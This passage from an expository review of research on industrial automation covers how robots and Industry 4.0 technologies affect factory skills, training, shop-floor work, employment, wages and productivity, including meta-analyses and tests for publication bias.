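For production and elementary workers, none of the three skill groups changed significantly. Firms hired fewer of these workers, while the number who left each year stayed about the same. Total employment at the automating firms was about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. In Spain, France and the Netherlands, by contrast, employment grew at firms that adopted robots. The results may differ because the Danish study covers many kinds of machinery and compares automating firms only with firms that automated later.

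Administrative and service employment also fell, but neither hiring nor departures clearly changed. Managerial and professional employment held steady even though firms hired fewer people into those jobs. Hellsten and colleagues suggest that some administrative workers moved into professional jobs at the same firm, a change that would not show up in job advertisements.

Training records show a change among production workers that does not appear in the job advertisements. Before automation, production and elementary workers took nearly 50 publicly funded courses per 100 workers each year. Afterwards, they took about five more. The most common subjects in the year after automation were transport, construction and metalworking, and 5% of the courses were in welding. This suggests that firms retrained existing staff instead of advertising for new skills.

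The records do not show whether the employer or the worker chose the course, and they leave out training from the machine's supplier. Courses per worker can also rise because there are fewer workers. If a plant keeps running 45 courses a year while its production workforce shrinks from 100 to 92, the rate rises from 45 to about 49 courses per 100 workers. The result therefore shows more training for each remaining worker, but not necessarily more training in total.

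### Hiring and training in Italian firms

The Danish machinery data cover little of the software and networks of Industry 4.0. Mondolo, Pedrini and Cucculelli (2026), in *Understanding the skill provision of the I4.0 digital transformation*, studied these technologies in 934 Italian firms, most of them small family businesses. In 2019 the firms reported which technologies they used, and in 2022 they reported whether they had acquired new skills over the previous three years.

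The researchers separated technical skills, such as installing and programming equipment, from business skills, such as managing money and materials or dealing with customers. More firms acquired new technical skills (27%) than new business skills (12%). Firms usually obtained technical skills by training their staff and business skills by hiring.

Mondolo and colleagues then compared firms that used different technologies:

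- software, such as cloud computing and programs for managing customers or production
- connected equipment and data tools, such as networked sensors, big-data analysis and augmented reality
- machines, meaning robots and 3D printers

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more likely firms using each technology were to obtain new skills than similar firms without it. Asterisks mark estimates significant at the 5% level.

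| How firms obtained the skills | Software | Connected equipment | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skills by training | +7.5* | +6.4* | +1.7 |
| Technical skills by hiring | +7.3* | +4.3 | −5.9 |
| Business skills by training | +1.5 | +3.7 | −0.2 |
| Business skills by hiring | +5.4* | +0.7 | +0.7 |

Firms that used software were more likely to hire for business skills, and firms that used connected equipment were more likely to provide training in technical skills. But software users also sought technical skills, and overall, software use was linked about twice as strongly to technical skills as to business skills. The exact figure for technical hiring is doubtful, because the estimated effect of 7.3 percentage points is larger than the 4.1% share of all firms that hired for technical skills.

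Mondolo and colleagues use an argument by the economist Gary Becker to explain why firms hire for some skills and train workers in others. Skills in negotiating or managing a budget are useful to many employers, so a firm that pays to teach them may lose the worker to a competitor. Knowing how one plant's sensors connect to its planning system is worth much less elsewhere, so the firm can expect to benefit from teaching it and is unlikely to find an applicant who already knows it.

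The lack of a significant result for robots and 3D printers fits the Finnish finding that new machines left the mix of skills unchanged. However, only about 9% of the Italian firms used such machines, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a rise of almost 6 percentage points in the share of firms acquiring technical skills.

The researchers tried to isolate the effect of technology by using the share of online sales in each firm's province as an instrumental variable, but this share predicts adoption only weakly. They advise treating the relationships as correlations.

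### Digital skills by occupation and age

Employers in surveys report whether they needed new skills, but not how many of their staff use them. Cedefop, the EU agency for vocational training, asked workers directly. In 2021 it surveyed about 46,000 employees in the EU, Norway and Iceland about the digital tasks in their jobs. The European Commission's *Employment and Social Developments in Europe (ESDE) 2023* (2023) gives the results:

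| Digital skill use | Share of employees | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16% | Programming, maintaining IT systems |
| Medium | 43% | Software for a particular occupation, spreadsheet formulas, databases |
| Low | 18% | Word processing, spreadsheets, presentations |
| Very low | 10% | Only email, web browsing or social media |
| None | 13% | No computing device |

Most European workers therefore use more than basic office software, but few write programs or maintain systems. An older survey by Cedefop, from 2014, shows how much the level of computer skills that jobs required differed between occupations:

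| Occupation, 2014 | No computer skills | Basic or moderate | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 2% | 73% | 25% |
| Technicians | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| Plant and machine operators | 37% | 58% | 5% |
| Building, craft and related workers | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| Elementary workers | 56% | 42% | 2% |

More than half of plant and machine operators needed some computer skills in 2014, but only one in 20 needed advanced ones. The pandemic probably widened the gap between occupations. Cedefop's *Setting Europe on course for a human digital transition* reports that 51% of workers in skilled occupations were using digital technology more often in 2021 than before the pandemic, compared with 24% of manual workers and 20% of those in elementary occupations.

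Digital tasks differ by age even among people with similar jobs. Sebastian Leitner and Stella Zilian used the 2021 survey to compare workers in the same occupation and industry (in Pouliakas and Santangelo, *Human-centred digital transitions and skill mismatches in European workplaces*, 2026). Those aged 25 to 34 were the most likely to do highly digital tasks, while older workers were more likely to do simple digital tasks or none. Women were less likely than men to do highly digital tasks. The European Commission found only small differences by age, but it used a measure that gives everyone in an occupation the same score.

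Leitner and Zilian found that training in computer skills depended on how digital the job was, with no clear pattern by age. People in highly digital jobs had a 40% to 50% chance of such training in the previous year, whether they were young or old. Older workers are less likely to have these jobs, so they get less training overall even if workers of all ages in the same kind of job are equally likely to get it. The survey covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether people do fewer digital tasks as they age or whether today's older workers always did fewer.

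### Whether the workers most at risk get training

The same Cedefop survey asked workers whether they had needed to learn new software or computerized machinery in the previous year, and how this had affected their tasks. In another chapter of Pouliakas and Santangelo's volume, Seamus McGuinness and colleagues compared the answers with workers' participation in job-related training. The last column adjusts for factors such as education, industry and working hours.

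| Effect of new technology on the worker's tasks | Share of workers | Took part in training | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology to learn | 58% | 51% | Comparison group |
| No change in tasks | 14% | 74% | +14 points |
| Lost tasks only | 5% | 81% | +20 points |
| Gained tasks only | 10% | 84% | +23 points |
| Lost and gained tasks | 13% | 88% | +26 points |

Part of this pattern follows from how the researchers defined the groups. They counted workers as affected by new technology only if those workers had to learn something new, and people who have to learn something are more likely to take a course. Comparing only the four groups that had new technology to learn is more informative. Among them, workers who lost tasks were about 6 points more likely to have trained than those whose tasks stayed the same, so employers did not neglect workers who had lost only some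 of their tasks. But the survey leaves out anyone who lost all their tasks and had not found other work, because it covers only people with jobs.

Workers with less education, part-time workers and those who had been with their employer longer were less likely to get training. McGuinness and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that people in occupations at high risk of automation take part in less adult education. Training and education therefore seem to be least common among the workers who have the most reason to prepare for a different job.

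Some of the difference may come from what workers want. Ziyue Zhu and Tianyu Yang, in the same volume, used the pandemic to study people whose jobs suddenly became more digital. These workers were about 40 percentage points more likely to want training in computer skills. The response was concentrated among men, city residents, highly educated workers and people in non-routine jobs. Workers in routine jobs responded little, even though automation may threaten them more. The survey does not show whether they saw no need for training or had no time for it.

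Studies of firms, several of which Mondolo and colleagues review, have reached different conclusions about whether technology leads employers to train more. Pedota and colleagues (2023) found that Italian firms with Industry 4.0 technologies provided more computer training, including for staff outside IT. Brunello and colleagues (2023) found that firms trained less after adopting advanced digital technologies. They suggest that the technology may replace work that required formal training, or that firms may hire people who already have the new skills or let staff learn informally. The findings could also differ because of what the studies count as training, since time spent learning from a more experienced colleague rarely appears in the data.

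Employers' training cannot help people they never hire, such as the young Germans who would have started in manufacturing if robots had not spread. These young people depend on schools, public courses and apprenticeships at other firms to prepare them for different work.

### Cross-sectoral skills and trade knowledge

Many accounts of Industry 4.0 predict that demand will shift from knowledge of a particular trade to skills that apply across sectors. The Danish results support this for managers and professionals, whose employers asked for more social skills and personal qualities. They do not support it for production workers, although the keyword lists would probably have missed some changes in machine work. Danish production workers mostly took courses in particular trades, such as welding. In Italy, firms acquired new technical skills more than twice as often as new business skills.

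Digital skills also apply across sectors, and far more factory workers have them than before, but they are still a small part of what most jobs require. The European Commission calculated the share of each occupation's listed skills that are digital, much as Genz and colleagues did for Germany. In 2021, about 90% of EU workers were in occupations where this share was below 10%. Only 3% were in occupations where it was 20% or more, all of them IT occupations.

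Like the German measure, this one does not show how often people use each skill. But a machinist who uses production software all day still has to choose tools and read drawings. The evidence suggests that in most jobs, cross-sectoral skills add to trade knowledge more than they replace it.

Germany took the same approach when it revised its metal and electrical apprenticeships in 2018. These apprenticeships combine paid work at a firm with classes at a vocational school and usually last three and a half years. The revision covered 11 occupations, including industrial mechanics, machinists and mechatronics technicians, who work on machines that combine mechanical and electronic parts. Employers and the metalworkers' union agreed to keep the existing occupations instead of creating a new one for Industry 4.0.

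The new rules added a compulsory topic on digital work, data protection and information security, which firms teach alongside the trade throughout the apprenticeship. They also introduced optional modules of about eight weeks in subjects such as programming, IT security and 3D printing. An apprentice machinist still learns to cut metal to a given tolerance, and may also learn to design a part for a 3D printer. Firms choose whether to offer the modules, so two apprentices can qualify in the same occupation with different digital skills, depending on the equipment and trainers at their plants.

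## Studies of work inside factories

Training rules and job advertisements describe what workers should be able to do, but not what they do during a shift. To learn this, researchers visit factories, interview the people there and watch them work. Much of what they find does not appear in other data. For example, if an operator hears a part coming loose and tightens it, the machine keeps running, and the plant's records show neither a stoppage nor a repair.

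### Faults that never reach the records

The German sociologist Sabine Pfeiffer looked for this kind of work on assembly lines. Her paper *Robots, Industry 4.0 and humans* (2016) draws on 62 interviews at five German companies, 38 of them with assembly workers. Four of the companies made car parts, and the fifth built specialized machinery. The interviews began in 2006, and observations of whole shifts continued until about 2008.

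At one supplier, a switch on a conveyor belt sometimes failed to switch back after a part had passed. A worker would loosen it with a spanner, move it a millimetre and tighten it again, because fetching an electrician would have taken far too long. At another supplier, a robot arm occasionally set a part down crooked. Workers adjusted the arm after the first jam, knowing that every further jam would make the problem worse.

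Experienced workers listen to the whole shop floor and notice a change in the noise before they know the cause. They don't fully trust the sensors. A reading that stays exactly the same for too long may mean the sensor has failed, so they check it against the machine. They have more checking to do when the planning software lists parts as in stock but nobody can find them.

One worker described a machine with 40 outlet valves. A tiny crack in any valve spoiled the vacuum, and it was hard to tell which one had cracked. The workers kept notes on the problem and persuaded their boss to have a mechanic replace all 40 valves every six months. They had in effect designed a maintenance schedule, although 90% of the plant's assembly workers were classed as unskilled or semi-skilled.

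### Whether assembly is routine work

Pfeiffer argues that labour-market researchers class assembly as routine because it looks repetitive from outside. An assembler may fit the same part every minute, but the parts vary slightly, tools wear down and suppliers change their moulds. In her view, the line keeps running because workers use their experience to deal with these changes.

Pfeiffer's account is a good objection to giving a whole occupation one label, but a weaker one to the idea of routine tasks. Nobody has written down rules for recognizing an unfamiliar noise, so much of the work Pfeiffer describes was never routine under the 2003 definition. Researchers make a mistake when they label assemblers as routine workers and then treat everything assemblers do as automatable. This mistake affects Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate and, to a lesser degree, the German figures on the decline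 of routine jobs.

In *The 'Future of Employment' on the Shop Floor*, Pfeiffer found more non-routine work in German production jobs than researchers usually assume, especially among people with vocational training who work with machines. She concludes that whether robots or algorithms can take over such work "is not a question of routine".

Some factory work is simple, though. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, put low-skilled jobs at about 23% of German manufacturing employment in 2013. These jobs included feeding machines at short intervals, repetitive packing and monotonous monitoring. Pfeiffer would argue that even these jobs take experience, but they may take much less than tending a line of robots.

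Pfeiffer's interviews also predate software that learns from examples, which might now detect some of the noises that only experienced workers could recognize in 2006. She responds that each added sensor or robot makes the system more complex and gives it new ways to fail. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the new failures create as much work as the machines remove.

### What steelworkers still do

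*Smart manufacturing and tasks automation in the steel industry* (Antonazzo, Stroud and Weinel, 2023) examines an industry in which many plants already run with little manual work. It draws on 42 interviews and written responses from Germany, Spain, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, 33 from large steel companies and nine from trade unions. The researchers held the interviews remotely because of the pandemic, and they did not speak to steelworkers.

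One Italian company had installed cameras that detect a one-millimetre scratch on steel strip moving at 10 metres per second. But the software learns from examples, and the company's automation manager said someone who understands steel has to choose them. If people keep including a harmless mark in the examples, the software begins to treat that mark as important and gives less weight to defects that matter.

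A Spanish maker of special steel expected its rolling line to become almost fully automatic, with people still inspecting the finished product and reworking faulty pieces. According to a Spanish union representative, workers at automated furnaces and rolling mills mainly interpret data and change settings when something unexpected happens. They also need to understand the process well enough to reject a bad suggestion from the software.

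Antonazzo and colleagues call older automation "deterministic" because it follows a fixed sequence of instructions, and Industry 4.0 "probabilistic" because its software finds patterns in data and suggests what to do. They propose replacing the division of tasks into routine and non-routine with a four-segment scale. The examples in the table apply this scale to a steel plant.

| Role of the worker | Example |
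|---|---|
| None, because the machine does the whole task | Measuring the thickness of the strip |
| Monitoring | Watching an automatic rolling line |
| Regular intervention | Changing settings when the steel behaves unexpectedly |
| Leading, with technology as an aid | Reworking a faulty piece of special steel |

The scale is better than a simple division at describing how people and machines share work. But it is less useful for prediction because, unlike the 2003 categories, it offers no rule for telling in advance where a task will fall.

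### The same work with fewer workers

Antonazzo and colleagues conclude that mass unemployment in steel is unlikely, because automated plants still depend on human judgement. This does not follow from their interviews, since a plant that cannot run without experienced people may still need far fewer of them.

Pfeiffer describes a German car-body plant where a worker in charge of eight welding and handling robots stepped in 20 to 30 times per shift, mostly to prevent faults. About 90% of the plant's workers had at least three years of vocational training. Yet between 2001 and 2014, the number of workers fell by 32% as automation increased by 25%. Nobody was laid off, which Pfeiffer attributes to strong unions.

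Pfeiffer's evidence contradicts the claim that only simple work remains, but not the claim that automation reduces factory employment. She writes that the amount of human work at the car-body plant fell while its role became more important. Suppose a plant has 96 robots and each worker looks after eight, so it needs 12 workers per shift. If better controls let each worker look after 12 robots, the plant needs only eight workers, a third fewer, though those who remain may intervene as often as before and need even more experience.

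### Measuring skills at each step of production

Interviews show which skills matter but rarely how many workers need them. In *Not all technological change is equal*, Combemale, Whitefoot and colleagues (2021) measured this for workers who make optoelectronic devices, which use light to send and receive information. They collected data on 481 production steps from four companies, whose five designs made up 42% to 44% of world output.

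For each step, the researchers recorded details such as how long it took, which machines it used and how many workers it needed. They also rated the skills it required on O*NET's seven-point scales for controlling equipment, seeing fine detail and finger dexterity. On the dexterity scale, putting coins in a parking meter is an example of level 2, and assembling the inside of a wristwatch is an example of level 6. No step rated above 5.

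The researchers put these data into an engineering model of the factory. It assumes that whichever input is scarcest limits a step:

output of a step = the lowest of what its machines, workers, materials and earlier steps allow

If the machines can handle 100 parts an hour, the workers 80 and the earlier steps 90, the step produces 80. The model works backwards from a target output to calculate the number of operators needed at each step. Adding up the operators by skill level gives the factory's demand for each level.

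The companies differed in two ways. Some had automated more of their assembly, and some had merged parts, so that they made as one piece what others assembled from several. In a real factory, both changes may happen together. The model separates them by changing one and keeping the other constant:

| Parts | Automation | Labour's share of production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly separate | Low | 44% |
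| Partly merged | Low | 31% |
| Partly merged | High | 23% |
| Mostly merged | High | 18% |

The difference between the first two rows comes from merging parts, and the difference between the second and third comes from automation. Nobody had yet sold the design in the last row, so its figures are more speculative.

Both changes reduce the number of operators needed for the same output. The first round of merging alone cuts it from 228 to 160. But the two changes affect skill requirements differently:

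| Change | Operators at low skill (level 1) | At medium skill (levels 2–4) | At high skill (level 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Little change | Large fall | Small fall |
| Merging parts | Fall | Rise | Fall |

If a factory did both, the effects on medium-skill work would partly cancel out. Comparing its workforce before and after could then suggest that technology had hardly changed the demand for those skills, although each change separately had a sizeable effect.

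### Why automation and merged parts have different effects

Combemale and colleagues attribute the results to how easily a factory can separate tasks and give them to different workers or machines. In their explanation, as in Autor and Thompson's model of expertise, the hardest task in a job determines the level of skill the job requires.

Some of the companies had automated picking up components and placing them on a base, which was mostly medium-skill work and easy to separate from other tasks. Attaching an optical fibre is harder to automate because the worker has to line it up in several directions while controlling the force. Much of the most skilled work therefore stayed manual. Automation also created simple tasks, such as loading parts, changing empty reels and watching the machine, that were not worth automating.

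Merging parts into one piece removes some of the most skilled work, such as aligning them by hand. Merging also combines tasks that used to be separate. For example, one operator might load a machine, which takes skill level 1, while another adjusts it, which takes level 3. If the new process makes these tasks inseparable, one person does both and needs level 3. Mistakes also become more expensive because a failure in one part can ruin the others, so the company has less use for workers with only basic skills.

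The model keeps output constant, so it leaves out any productivity effect and cannot predict the total number of jobs.

Combemale and colleagues also found that no combination of automation and merged parts was clearly cheapest, because production costs overlapped. They suggest that companies could consider the effect on workers without losing competitiveness. However, their cost comparison places low-automation assembly in lower-wage parts of East Asia and high-automation assembly in the United States. An American plant may therefore have less choice than the overlap suggests, although merging parts saved money in both places.

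### Who programs the machines

After a plant has chosen its machines, managers still decide who programs them and who deals with faults. Nijland, Trotta and colleagues (2025), in *Jobs and Skills of Production Workers at Manufacturing SMEs*, studied this at six small and medium-sized Dutch manufacturers. They interviewed a manager and a production worker at each, along with seven outside experts. They set out to study artificial intelligence, robots, and augmented and virtual reality, but none of the firms used augmented or virtual reality. The firms used robots for tasks such as cutting and bending metal, and some used AI to schedule orders.

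At these firms, production work had split into two roles. A few "foreman-production workers" programmed the machines and dealt with faults, while a larger group of machine operators did the remaining work.

| Feature of the job | Machine operators | Foreman-production workers |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of tasks | Low | High |
| Complexity | Low | High |
| Problem-solving | Low | High |
| Freedom within a production process | Low | Low |
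| Physical strain | Low | Low |

Workers often started a large order at the end of the day, let the robots run overnight and checked the results in the morning. Managers said they gave programming and fault-finding to a few people because most operators lacked the skills. This can prolong the lack of skills, since operators who never deal with faults have little chance to learn how. Pfeiffer found that assembly workers learned most from hands-on work, including repairs to their own machines.

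Nijland and colleagues warn that machine operators may be losing skills. Their evidence for this is weak because they interviewed people only once and had no earlier measurements. One worker told them that "the tasks are pretty much the same as they were before", only faster. The study gives better evidence of a gap between the two roles than of change in either one.

The economist Susan Helper described the same choice to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 21 April 2026. Her *Written Testimony* (Helper, 2026) gives the example of a collaborative robot, which works beside people without a cage. The worker may only hand parts to the robot the right way round, or may program the robot to fetch things and support the work. Simpler programming tools make the second arrangement easier than it used to be.

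Helper argued that the second approach is better for firms as well as workers, because people who solve problems catch errors early and adapt when products change. She told Congress that the evidence for this is strong and consistent, but her testimony presents weaker evidence than that. It supports the claim that replacing workers often brings disappointing productivity gains by citing a newspaper article about an Ohio factory. The testimony is more useful as an account of how firms could organize the work than as evidence that this approach always benefits them.

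Helper suggests some reasons why more firms don't do this. Operators need training, access to the machine's data and the authority to act on it, while many small manufacturers still separate planning from manual work. Low pay is another obstacle. She cites a March 2026 working paper by Ben Armstrong and John Liu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which reports that a quarter of America's 9 million production workers earned less than $18 an hour in 2024, the starting wage at the retailer Walmart. A plant that pays so little will struggle to attract people who can program robots, but one with thin profit margins may be unable to pay more until its productivity rises.

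Armstrong and Liu also describe an MIT programme that trains "technologists" to work with technicians, engineers and managers. Liu and Bonvillian (2024), in *The Technologist*, give the example of Neha, a process engineer at a plant that cut semiconductor wafers. Several processes were out of control, and she could not fix them all alone. During coffee breaks, she taught operators and technicians the principles behind the processes, then worked with the operators to make changes.

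A technologist can spread problem-solving across the shop floor in this way, but creating the new occupation doesn't guarantee it. A plant could also give the technologist all the programming and leave everyone else to load parts, much as the Dutch firms did with their foremen.

### What a few plants can establish

A study of one plant can disprove a claim about all plants. For example, if semi-skilled assemblers at one German supplier diagnose faults and plan maintenance, then assembly is not always simple routine work. Researchers need a representative sample to say how common this is.

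Neither sample was random, so neither supports even a rough estimate of how many plants have such work. Pfeiffer chose her companies for their variety, and Antonazzo and colleagues found theirs through partners in a steel-industry project. Companies that agree to take part may also be prouder of how they treat their workers. If researchers had picked five plants at random and found such work in all five, they could be fairly confident that more than half of all plants have it, because at a true share of 55%, that result would occur only about 5% of the time.

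Combemale and colleagues cover a large share of the optoelectronics industry, so their figures are good evidence about it. The exact effects will probably differ in a car plant or a bakery, where machines take over different tasks. Their explanation may apply more widely, and other researchers can test it by checking whether skill requirements rise wherever a new process makes tasks harder to separate.

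## What the pooled studies of robots find

A study of a few factories cannot show whether its results are typical. Economists have published thousands of estimates of how robots affect jobs, pay and productivity, but these often disagree, even on whether an effect is positive or negative. A meta-analysis collects the estimates, converts them to one scale and averages them. It can also test whether researchers and journals have favoured certain results.

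### Putting the estimates on one scale

One study may estimate the percentage change in a region's employment for each additional robot per thousand workers, and another the difference in hours worked between firms with and without robots. Averaging these numbers would make no sense. Meta-analysts therefore often convert each estimate to a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things move together when the other factors in the analysis stay constant. It runs from −1 to +1:

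r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. The degrees of freedom, df, are roughly the number of observations minus the number of factors in the analysis. If a study finds that robots reduce employment, with t = −2 and df = 396, then r = −2 / √(4 + 396) = −0.10.

In *Do robots boost productivity?*, Schneider (2025) classifies partial correlations as small starting at 0.07, moderate at 0.17 and large at 0.33. These thresholds come from a comparison of 22,000 partial correlations in economics.

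A serious drawback of the scale is that it does not measure how many jobs or how much output robots add or remove. It also depends on what a study compares, because that can affect the degrees of freedom. A t-statistic of 2.6 gives an r of 0.56 with 15 degrees of freedom and 0.011 with 55,000. In Schneider's data, the productivity estimates from Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of US industries average 0.55, and those from the study of French robot buyers average 0.011.

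A firm's productivity depends on many things besides robots, such as whether it has just lost a large customer. Much of this variation averages out across an industry, so the partial correlation tends to be higher in industry data than in firm data, even if robots have the same effect. The low French figure therefore doesn't mean that robots made little difference to the firms that bought them.

### Testing for selective publication

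If robots had no effect on wages, about half of all studies would find a fall by chance and about half would find a rise. If journals then published only the statistically significant falls, small published studies would report large wage losses and very large ones would report losses close to zero. This is because a small study has a wide margin of error, so its result is significant only if the estimated fall is large, while a very large study can reach significance with a tiny fall.

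Without this selection, the results of small studies would still vary more, but they would lie evenly on both sides of the average. On a graph of estimates against their precision, they form an upside-down funnel. If one side of the funnel is thin, some results may be missing. A simple equation tests for this:

r = β₀ + β₁ × standard error of r

The slope, β₁, measures how much results shift in one direction as studies become less precise. The constant, β₀, is the result expected from a perfectly precise study, so researchers use it as the corrected average. For example, if β₀ is 0 and β₁ is −2, a study with a standard error of 0.05 should report −0.10 and one with a standard error of 0.01 should report −0.02. Their simple average is −0.06, although the corrected effect is zero. Meta-analysts call the bias severe if the slope is above 2 or below −2.

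Correcting for bias has changed conclusions before. According to *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025), Doucouliagos and Stanley found in 2009 that minimum wage studies were heavily biased towards finding job losses. After they corrected for this, the average effect on employment was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

A funnel plot can also be lopsided without publication bias. If small studies happen to cover industries where robots did more harm, their estimates will be more negative even if researchers publish every result.

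### Average effects on employment and wages

*Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic, 2025) pooled estimates for both employment and wages. *Robots and wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) used a much larger collection of wage estimates. The table compares the results of both papers with Schneider's productivity results.

| Meta-analysis | Outcome | Estimates | Studies | Average effect | Sign of selective publication |
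|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarascio and colleagues | Employment | 644 | 33 | Near zero | None that is clear |
| Guarascio and colleagues | Wages | 195 | 19 | Near zero | Towards losses |
| Jurkat and colleagues | Wages | 2,468 | 55 | Near zero | Little overall, but towards losses in papers on the US |
| Schneider | Productivity | 1,849 | 85 | Small gain at best | Strongly towards gains |

*Will robot replace workers?*, a 2024 working-paper version by Guarascio and colleagues, reports average partial correlations of −0.02 for employment and −0.03 for wages before any correction. Both are too close to zero to count as even small effects. After correction, the average for employment is between −0.006 and +0.024, depending on the version of the test.

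Other meta-analyses have found similar results. *Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?* (Logchies, Coupé and Reed, 2024) pooled 2,586 estimates and found no clear evidence of a sizeable effect on wages. Tier's master's thesis found no meaningful relationship between robots and employment. The meta-analyses probably pooled many of the same papers, so their similar results are more a check on the methods than new evidence.

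### Where the results are worse

Guarascio and colleagues compared estimates while accounting for differences in countries, methods and groups of workers. They report worse results for the United States, for manufacturing and for middle-skilled occupations. Employment estimates for the United States were about 0.09 lower than otherwise similar ones for the EU. Wage estimates for the United States and the EU were both lower than those for other rich countries, by about the same amount.

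Wage estimates for manufacturing were 0.10 lower than for other sectors, and those for medium-skilled workers were 0.23 lower than otherwise similar estimates. The gap for medium-skilled workers shrinks to 0.04 when estimates are compared only within the same study. The analysis also uses 17 characteristics to explain wage results from only 19 studies, so one unusual study could strongly affect the findings.

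Jurkat and colleagues pooled almost three times as many studies and found no economically significant wage effect for any group of countries or workers. In an earlier version with 53 papers, *Robots and Wages* (2023), they also found more negative results for manufacturing. The evidence for lower wages is therefore more consistent in manufacturing than among middle-skilled workers, although the effect seems small even in manufacturing.

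Employment results also depend on research methods. Guarascio and colleagues found that they were about 0.08 more positive in studies that did not try to separate causation from correlation. This may be because firms that are already growing are more likely to buy robots.

### Whether researchers favour bad news about wages

Guarascio and colleagues ran six versions of the test for selective publication. None found a significant bias in the employment results. For wages, three versions found a significant bias towards wage losses, and their corrected wage effect is positive, at 0.04 to 0.09. The other three found no significant bias, and their corrected wage effect lies between −0.03 and zero.

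Jurkat and colleagues found little selection overall, but found that papers on the United States favoured negative wage results. The two teams may disagree because Guarascio and colleagues used wage estimates only from papers that also studied employment. That left 19 studies, so a few papers could change the test's result. Papers on the United States may also have caused the selection in this smaller collection, in which case the two findings would be compatible.

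Some of the wage losses reported for the United States may therefore be exaggerated. Jurkat and colleagues tested only wage results, so their finding does not apply to estimates of American job losses. Evidence of selection across many papers also does not show that any particular paper is wrong.

A test for selective publication cannot detect mistakes that studies share. Guarascio and colleagues warn that researchers often copy influential work, such as Acemoglu and Restrepo's American study, including its instrumental variables. If a widely used instrument is flawed, pooling 20 studies that rely on it makes the average look more precise without making it more accurate.

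### A small gain in productivity

Of the estimates Schneider collected of robots' effect on productivity, 57% were positive and statistically significant, and only 3% were negative and significant. The simple average was 0.093, which counts as a small effect, but it fell to 0.010 when he gave more weight to precise estimates.

The test for selective publication gave a slope between 2.1 and 3.1, which indicates severe selection. After correction for this, the average effect was between 0.002 and 0.007. Other correction methods gave estimates of up to 0.044, still below the threshold for a small effect.

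Schneider found a second sign of selection in the t-values. Noticeably more estimates fell just above 1.96, the conventional threshold for significance, than just below it. Researchers may have tried different specifications until their results crossed the threshold. One statistical model of the publication process implies that a significant negative estimate was almost 20 times less likely to appear than a significant positive one. In a more flexible version of the model, it was about six times less likely, with a wide margin of error.

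Economists generally expect new technology to raise productivity, so a researcher who finds no gain may suspect a mistake and keep looking. In theory, robots can either raise or lower wages, which may be why wage results show less selection.

Schneider also works for VDMA, the association of German machinery makers, though he writes in a personal capacity. VDMA's members would presumably prefer a larger effect, so his job there is no reason to think he understated it.

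Because partial correlations are hard to interpret, Schneider repeated the analysis with 977 estimates of the percentage change in productivity for a 1% increase in robots. The corrected figure was 0.003%. At that rate, doubling the number of robots would raise productivity by about 0.2%, though doubling is a small change where there are few robots to begin with.

The best-known single estimate is much larger. Graetz and Michaels calculated that labour productivity in the 17 countries they studied would have been 5.1% lower without robots. When Bekhtiar and colleagues repeated the analysis using only manufacturing and mining, where most of the robots are, the effect was half as large.

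### What a small gain means for displaced workers

If robots hardly raise productivity, the productivity effect is too weak to offset much displacement. Schneider links his results to "so-so" automation in the task model.

He also found signs that the gains are shrinking. Effects were smaller in data centred on the years after 2007, in manufacturing and in rich countries, which have the most robots. Factories may have automated the most suitable tasks first, before moving on to those where robots have less of an advantage. The differences are small, though, with none above 0.02 on the partial correlation scale.

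If displacement is strong, a weak productivity effect should lower wages, but the pooled wage effect is close to zero. Either robots displaced fewer workers than many people feared, or something else, such as new tasks, made up for much of the loss. The meta-analyses cannot separate these explanations because they pool only the net result.

Robots can also raise output a lot while raising productivity only a little. If a factory with 100 workers makes 1,000 parts a day and expands to 110 workers and 1,100 parts, output per worker stays at ten, even if robots made the expansion possible. This is probably not the main explanation for small productivity gains, since output grew much faster than employment at the Spanish, French and Dutch firms that adopted robots.

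The gains at firms that adopt robots may partly disappear in statistics for whole industries or economies. Schneider found smaller effects in industry data than in firm data, possibly because adopters took sales from their rivals. If workers leave factories for less productive service jobs, that also lowers productivity across the economy.

The gains may also take time to appear, because a plant has to redesign its production and train people before it benefits from a robot. Schneider cites research showing that the steam engine's contribution to growth took about 100 years to peak. But if factories were learning slowly, newer data should show larger effects, and he found smaller ones.

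### What an average near zero can hide

An average effect of zero can hide gains for some workers and losses for others. If robots raise engineers' pay by 3% and lower machine operators' pay by 3%, a study covering equal numbers of each will find an average effect of zero, the same result as if robots had no effect on anyone. The German regional study found a similar pattern in employment, with losses in manufacturing and gains in services.

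Effects can also differ between industries that use the same robots. *Robots, ICT and employment* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, compares sectors in 20 EU countries between 1995 and 2020. It finds that the effect of robots on employment depends on conditions such as how many robots a sector had at the start and how intensively it used information technology.

The average is also taken across estimates or studies, not workers. One paper supplied 549 of Schneider's 1,849 estimates, so he adjusted the weights to stop it from dominating. But if every study counts equally, a study of a small country has as much influence as a study of China. Guarascio and colleagues also excluded studies of how robots abroad affect jobs at home, so their average leaves out factory jobs that Mexico loses to American robots.

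### Different questions in one average

Studies of firms, industries and regions also measure different things:

| What the study compares | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Do adopters hire more than other firms? | Jobs lost at competitors |
| Industries | Does employment grow more slowly where there are more robots? | Jobs gained or lost in other industries |
| Regions | Do places with more robots fall behind? | Changes that affect all regions equally |
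| Individual workers | Do people in exposed jobs lose work or pay? | People whom firms never hire |

All four answers can be correct even if some are positive and others negative. In the French study, employment rose by 3.5% at firms that bought robots but fell by an estimated 3.2% in their industry as a whole. The average of these two numbers is close to zero, which doesn't describe what happened at the firms or in the industry.

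Meta-analysts try to deal with this by recording the level of each estimate and checking whether it affects the result. For employment, Guarascio and colleagues found more positive effects in studies of individual workers but no other clear differences between levels. For wages in country-level data, they found more positive effects, while Jurkat and colleagues found more negative ones in the 2023 version of their study.
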